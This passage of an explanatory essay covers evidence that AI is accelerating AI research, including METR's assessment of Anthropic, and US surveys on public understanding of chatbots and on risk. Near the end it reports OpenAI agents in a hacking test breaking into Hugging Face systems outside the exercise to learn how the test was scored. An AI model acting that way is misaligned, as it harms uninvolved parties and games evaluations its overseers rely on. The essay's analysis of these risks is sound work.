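where labour includes work by both people and AI, and compute means the computers available for research. Ten times as much labour with the same computers gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the speed. If the software gets twice as good and only the labour benefits, research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Putting this into the growth model raises the value of r needed for acceleration from 1 to about 1.8. With r = 2, the first three doublings would take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months, and with r = 1.5 each would take longer than the last.

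In this formula, more labour always helps. But labour and compute may not replace each other so easily. If the speed is 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute), and labour and compute both start at 1, ten times as much labour with the same compute gives 1.8 times the speed, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily AI companies can replace compute with research labour. In their first version, companies could do so readily. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two became complements, so a shortage of either held research back. The answer therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a fixed size, so compute limits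 research less. But if researchers have to test an idea at full size before they can trust it, their experiments need more compute as the models grow.

Whitfill returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note written with Tom Cunningham. METR describes it as an account of a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Such a model shows which quantities matter, but measuring them requires data from inside the AI companies, which keep most of it secret.

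### What Anthropic measured about itself

Anthropic, which has published the most figures, says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main programs, and that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had such tools. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware points out that the company reported these figures itself, without an audit, within days of filing to go public.

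Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. From the figure and standard economic models, he concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though others at METR disagree.

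If coding contributes a fixed share s of a researcher's output, eight times the code multiplies that output by 8^s. The output doubles if s is a third, but rises by only about half if s is a fifth. If AI-written code is twice as long as it needs to be, the useful increase in code is fourfold, and with s at a third the output rises by about 60%.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so asking employees is unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but trials are now hard to run because some programmers keep out the tasks on which AI helps most, for fear of having to do them without it. METR (2026) quotes a programmer in its follow-up study who avoided submitting tasks that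 AI could do in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

METR (2026) also surveyed people about their own use of AI. They typically said that it made their work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much and made them three times as fast. The gap between these answers is plausible, since people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise bother to do. A company whose employees all say they work three times as fast may therefore be progressing at much less than three times its old rate.

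In the spring, Anthropic suggested that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interprets this to mean that the AI is as valuable as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considers this very unlikely, but says he would expect powerful AI much sooner if he came to believe it.

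### METR's assessment

Outsiders learned more when METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its staff could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, records of algorithmic progress, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens.

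METR mainly used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to passages in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

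The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

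The result also depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which METR included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 before these models were added. Zvi notes that one could still read the public models alone as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the rate otherwise unchanged.

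A single jump could come from something other than faster research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a larger model than Anthropic's earlier ones, in which case progress could slow again. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its index above Epoch AI's independent one, and mentions an attempt by Ramez Naam, a critic of METR's time-horizon charts, to convert the Mythos score to the public scale. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, fits the old trend, as expected if size explained the jump. The three newer models weaken the size explanation, and METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

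METR says its figure could also be too high because the index consists of tasks that a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks that are harder to define. Companies can train models directly on work that a program can check, so one would expect the fastest progress on the kind of tasks in the index. Infobae adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable.

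### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also guessed that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate would have been about 1.2 without AI.

People at Anthropic told METR that AI still sped up research mainly as an assistant rather than by working autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a whole company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

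Under Greenblatt's formula, twelve times the labour with the same computers would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about double the 1.9 that METR measured. A speed-up of 1.9 from labour alone would require 3.2 times as much labour, which is close to the 4 that Greenblatt had found hard to believe. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

But the computing power available to researchers also changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. This is separate from training compute, which METR had ruled out as the cause of the acceleration. If labour and research compute both grow by a factor of 1.9, progress also speeds up by a factor of 1.9, without a threefold gain in labour. Tadepalli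 concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is then below 50%, and says that this doesn't depend on the particular formula.

This is partly a question of accounting, since by Tadepalli's own argument Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster. But it matters because a company can copy software for almost nothing, while it has to pay for chips, wait for them and find the power to run them. If he is right, the loop needs a growing supply of hardware to keep accelerating. He also concludes that restricting compute for research would slow the acceleration more than METR's 80% implies.

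### The missing evidence

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, so the public has the benchmark trend and the judgment of people who saw the data, but little of the other evidence behind that judgment.

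Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. His reasons may be sincere, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it other reasons to guard its methods.

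METR has some standing to judge, because it had criticised Anthropic's earlier claims in the other direction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. By November, METR thought such an acceleration was happening.

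Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account, says the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below 2 times and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private figures, which would make "not yet twice" accurate but misleading.

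METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi. Some of these figures measure how fast the research goes and others how fast scores rise, but none suggests that AI made no difference.

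### Whether it will continue

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress in the following 12 months. This finding bears most directly on O'Shei's objection, but it is also one of the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR says it isn't confident in the result because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

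Zvi takes the absence of known bottlenecks very seriously and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data on automated research and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. METR notes that a simple model Kwa described in February 2026, before any of these results, predicted 99% automation around 2032.

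We can't tell from one year at about twice the old rate which of them is closer. In the growth model, r describes what research achieves when AI does all of it on a fixed number of computers, but at Anthropic people still direct the work and the supply of computers is growing. The same doubling could come from a loop with r above 1 that is just starting, or from a loop with r below 1 that added hardware boosts each year. We could distinguish them only if the hardware stopped growing, or if AI did so much of the research that the human share no longer mattered.

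## Public beliefs about the mechanism and the judgment of risk

Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, but they know how a chatbot writes a sentence. Most of the public doesn't. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question:

| Answer | Share |
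|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

*How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay analysing the poll's public data, reports similar confusion about training. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for them and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

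The database answer is understandable, because many chatbots now look up information on the web before they reply. The poll also described the correct answer as "guessing", which may have put off people who think chatbots perform too well to be guessing. But neither point explains why a third of people think chatbots follow rules written by programmers.

### Use without understanding

People who use chatbots a lot don't understand them much better than other people do. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey that asked 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. In April, YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stands for (large language model).

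| | All adults | Frequent users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know that a chatbot predicts words | 28% | 27% | *How do people think AI works?* |
| Think it looks up the answer | 45% | 44% | *How do people think AI works?* |
| Average score on 12 statements | 48% | 49% | Rutgers |
| Say they understand the basics of AI | 59% | 82% | Rutgers |
| Know what "LLM" stands for | 34% | 41% | YouGov |

Daily users are far more confident than other people but score only one point higher. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 12 statements would average 50%, though the comparison is unfair if people could also answer "not sure". The announcement doesn't list the statements, so we can't tell from the score which parts of the subject people get wrong.

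The public knows more about chatbots' mistakes than about how they work. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which about 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong and 68% rejected the idea that an internet connection stops it from making things up. In the Searchlight poll, only 51% knew that AI systems make things up, but that question was about the word "hallucination", which 21% took to mean that the AI creates images in its mind. People can evidently learn from experience that chatbots make mistakes without knowing the technical term.

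The essay on the Searchlight data suggests that people trust chatbots too much because they believe the answers come from a database. This is plausible, but general trust in AI is low. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 9% of Americans were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% had little or no confidence. The belief may do more harm by misdirecting people's caution. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers will expect mistakes to come from bad sources, so they may ask for its source and relax when it names one, even though a model can invent a source as easily as a fact.

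Good figures on public beliefs about the loops themselves are hard to find. In their questionnaires, neither Eom and colleagues nor the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether a chatbot learns from its conversations or can improve itself. The closest item may be Eom and colleagues' statement that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", with which 41.5% agreed and about 33% disagreed. People might agree either because they think AI has no will of its own or because they think it reliably obeys.

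Surveys outside the United States provide more information about people's awareness of AI and their feelings about it. In its 2025/26 survey, the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT) found that 97% of adults were aware of AI and 59% had used generative AI. Ipsos (2026) reports that across 32 countries, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and most likely to be excited about it (56%).

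### Concern and pace

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for the best models rose from four minutes to many hours, so overall concern hasn't risen with measured ability. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

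*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected its effect on society to be negative and 16% positive. Jobs are a more likely reason for these views than killer robots from films. In June, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs. The films probably don't explain much, since only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction when Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked for the first technology that came to mind, while 29% named chatbots.

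People who use AI more are less pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. There is only weak evidence that heavy users worry less because they understand the technology better. In the Searchlight poll, frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how AI systems learn to write, but regular users were no more likely than the public as a whole to know how a chatbot answers a question. Daily users in the Rutgers survey scored only one point above the average. The pattern could also arise because people who find AI useful come to like it, and people who dislike it avoid it.

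### What explanations change

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested how descriptions of language models affect people's beliefs about them. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to four groups. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. Everyone then rated how far they believed language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

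In this experiment, the companion video, which described models in human terms, raised people's ratings of how much models seem like minds. The machine and tool videos, which used mechanical terms, didn't change these ratings, though they did affect people's trust in the models and their overall feelings about them.

The team repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and got the same result. In the repeat, participants also used a model's responses to look up facts, and those who had watched the very short machine video were less likely to rely on responses that contradicted themselves. These results don't show whether learning the mechanism makes people more or less worried about AI's dangers, because trust in an answer is different from a judgment of risk, and the first experiment's questions about models didn't include perceived risk.

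Teaching the mechanism is also harder than it sounds. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where people without training in AI can replace a model's internal vectors with vectors from another text and see the prediction change. For example, they can make a model finish "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Paris". A study of 61 people compared the site with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to GPT-2. It did not establish which site taught more, although 21 of 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users.

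Earlier results are mixed too. Lincroft and colleagues describe a study in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson. They also cite some studies in which explanations gave people a more appropriate level of trust in language models, and others in which explanations led to too much trust.

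### A short explanation for a general reader

Most popular explanations stop at the next word. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for users, follows the process from the first predicted word to the stop token, but someone who knows only this might wonder how a chatbot can quote this morning's news. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) describes a jigsaw puzzle with explanatory cards, one of which says that ChatGPT is not a database. The card adds that a chatbot may also search the web, and that its answer won't necessarily match what the search finds. A journalist could cover the same ground, and the loops as well, in one paragraph:

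> A chatbot writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates which piece is likely to come next, adds one to the text and calculates again. It learned this from a huge amount of text and from practice on tasks where people or programs scored its answers. It can work through a problem this way, and it may search the web or run other programs. It can also write a convincing sentence that is false. Chatting with it doesn't retrain it, though the company may save notes about the user or train a later model on the conversation. Companies also use these models to help build new ones. This has probably sped up their research, but people still direct the work, and nobody knows how far it will go.

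A reader could accept all of this and still draw wrong conclusions about risk, four of which are common enough to examine separately.

### "It only predicts the next word, so it is harmless"

People who call language models harmless often describe them as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text written by a person with something to say.

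Bender and Alexander Koller had made the underlying argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. Its answers work for small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it knows only how words go together and has never connected them with bears or sticks.

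The argument that language models don't understand text is a serious one, but it doesn't imply that they are harmless, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" never claimed that it did. The paper warned that models would repeat the prejudices in their training text and that extremists could use them to produce propaganda in bulk. It also recounted a case in which software caused harm without understanding what it translated. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

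Yann LeCun has come closer to inferring from how the models work that they are harmless. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that current models mostly predict text and are less intelligent than a cat, and he dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. His claim is narrower than "harmless" and is the strongest version of the argument, that a system without real understanding, lasting memory or the ability to plan can cause accidents but can't take over the world.

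Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, gave the best-known reply on *60 Minutes* in October 2023. He agreed that the models just predict the next word, but argued that predicting it very accurately requires understanding the sentence. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, where yellow paint fades to white within a year and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

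One puzzle is weak evidence, since GPT-4 had seen many puzzles in training. The experiment in which Claude used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin is better evidence that models do more than stitch words together. But it doesn't fully answer Bender, who defines understanding as a connection between words and the world. Developers now also train models on images and on the results of running code, which the octopus never had, and this weakens one of her premises.

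People can judge the risk without settling whether models understand what they write. If a model writes a command that deletes a company's files, and other software runs the command, the files are gone whether or not the model understands what a file is. People who infer low risk from next-token prediction also overlook the feedback within an answer, as an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that base models learn by predicting the next token, but counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception because it confuses the training objective with the whole system, including its tools.

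### "It reads its own output, so it gets smarter as it runs"

Specialists rarely defend this claim in this form, but companies' descriptions of their products can encourage it. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024, it said the memory would improve the more people used it. OpenAI was describing saved notes, but a user could easily think it meant that the model itself would become more intelligent.

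The strongest version relies on feedback through the context. A model that writes out its reasoning solves problems it can't solve in one step, and an agent that reads an error message can fix its program. In AISI's hacking exercises, a higher token limit let the best models complete much longer tasks. An observer who watched an agent fail at a task and succeed hours later could reasonably say that it had got better.

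Running a model all day does not change its weights, so in a new conversation the next morning it would start from the beginning unless it had notes from the day before. Running longer can also make a model perform worse. For example, models without reasoning made more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones.

The inference therefore exaggerates the danger that a chatbot left running will become far more intelligent overnight. It can also distract people from a real danger, which is that a safety test with a low token limit may miss things a model can do only as an agent with a large token budget.

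### "It trains on its own output, so progress must stop"

In 2023, the social scientist Jathan Sadowski coined the term "Habsburg AI" for a system trained so heavily on the output of other AI systems that it becomes a grotesque mutant. The name refers to the royal family known for inbreeding. The idea spread quickly, and the 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse gave it scientific support. The strongest version of the argument is that human text is finite, chatbots are filling the web with their own writing, and developers can't reliably tell the two apart.

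The argument is correct that a model learns nothing from unchecked output, but the dramatic collapses happened in experiments where researchers threw away the human text, which companies have no reason to do. Training on model output can also help when the answers are checked, and this kind of training helped produce the reasoning models. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen faster since 2024, while the web was filling up with chatbot text.

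People who mistakenly expect models to degrade on their own have little reason to support tests, rules or research on safeguards, because waiting seems safe. It is still reasonable to have the narrower worry that models may lose rare knowledge that no benchmark measures.

### "AI writes AI code, so runaway growth has begun"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He described AI's help to AI researchers as a larval version of recursive self-improvement, though he accepted that this differs from a system that rewrites its own code without people. His case is stronger now, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and METR assessed in autumn 2026 that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate.

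The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of runaway growth. Since the 1950s, programmers have used compilers, programs that translate readable code into processor instructions. Compilers now produce nearly all such instructions, including those for their own next versions. A better compiler can make itself run faster by recompiling its own code, but repeating this gains little or nothing because the compiler has already applied its best method.

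Unlike a compiler, a language model can sometimes invent a better method, so the comparison between them is limited. For this reason, AI's use in research to improve AI deserves more attention than the share of code it writes. Runaway growth requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, even as good ideas get harder to find and experiments still need chips. A company could meet this condition while people still wrote half of its code, and having AI write all of the code wouldn't guarantee it.

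The inference is right about the kind of feedback, but a sign that the loop exists doesn't prove how strong it is. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the acceleration will stay modest because people still direct Anthropic's research.

### Risks with and without self-improvement

Many of the risks don't depend on models improving themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of American adults, more than 50 million people, use chatbots for medical advice. If each asked one question a month and one answer in a thousand contained a dangerous mistake, they would get more than 50,000 dangerous answers a month, even if the models' weights never changed.

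Misuse doesn't require a model to improve itself either, because the person who wants to commit fraud or break into a computer supplies the intention. If every company stopped training new models, criminals could keep using the existing ones and would probably get better at it as they built tools around the models.

Agents can also exceed their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the exercise. METR, which investigated, thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. To do this, they needed a goal, tools, a weak barrier and a loop in which each result shaped the next step, but they didn't need to redesign themselves. Four in ten Americans believe that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, which is hard to reconcile with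 this incident.

Other risks depend on how fast AI improves AI. Suppose a government needs two years to write a safety rule and put it into force. If progress becomes twice as fast, models advance as far in those two years as they used to in four, so the rule may address systems that companies have already replaced. Safety tests have the same problem if designing a good test takes longer than training the next model.

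Speed can also concentrate power. If two companies each gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, with one of them six months, or 7 points, ahead, and only the leader doubled its pace, its lead would grow to 21 points after a year. At the old pace, its rival would need another 18 months to reach the leader's position at that point. The most serious worry is losing control, because if AI systems do most of the research, and do it much faster than people can review it, a flaw in one model could pass into its successors before anyone notices.

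A hospital worried about false medical answers can check answers before patients see them, and a company can limit what its agents can access. Neither measure slows down AI research. People who worry mainly about speed may instead want limits on the computing power used for research, or independent observers inside the companies to measure the pace. The 63% of Americans who told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly could be worried about either kind of risk, or about their jobs.
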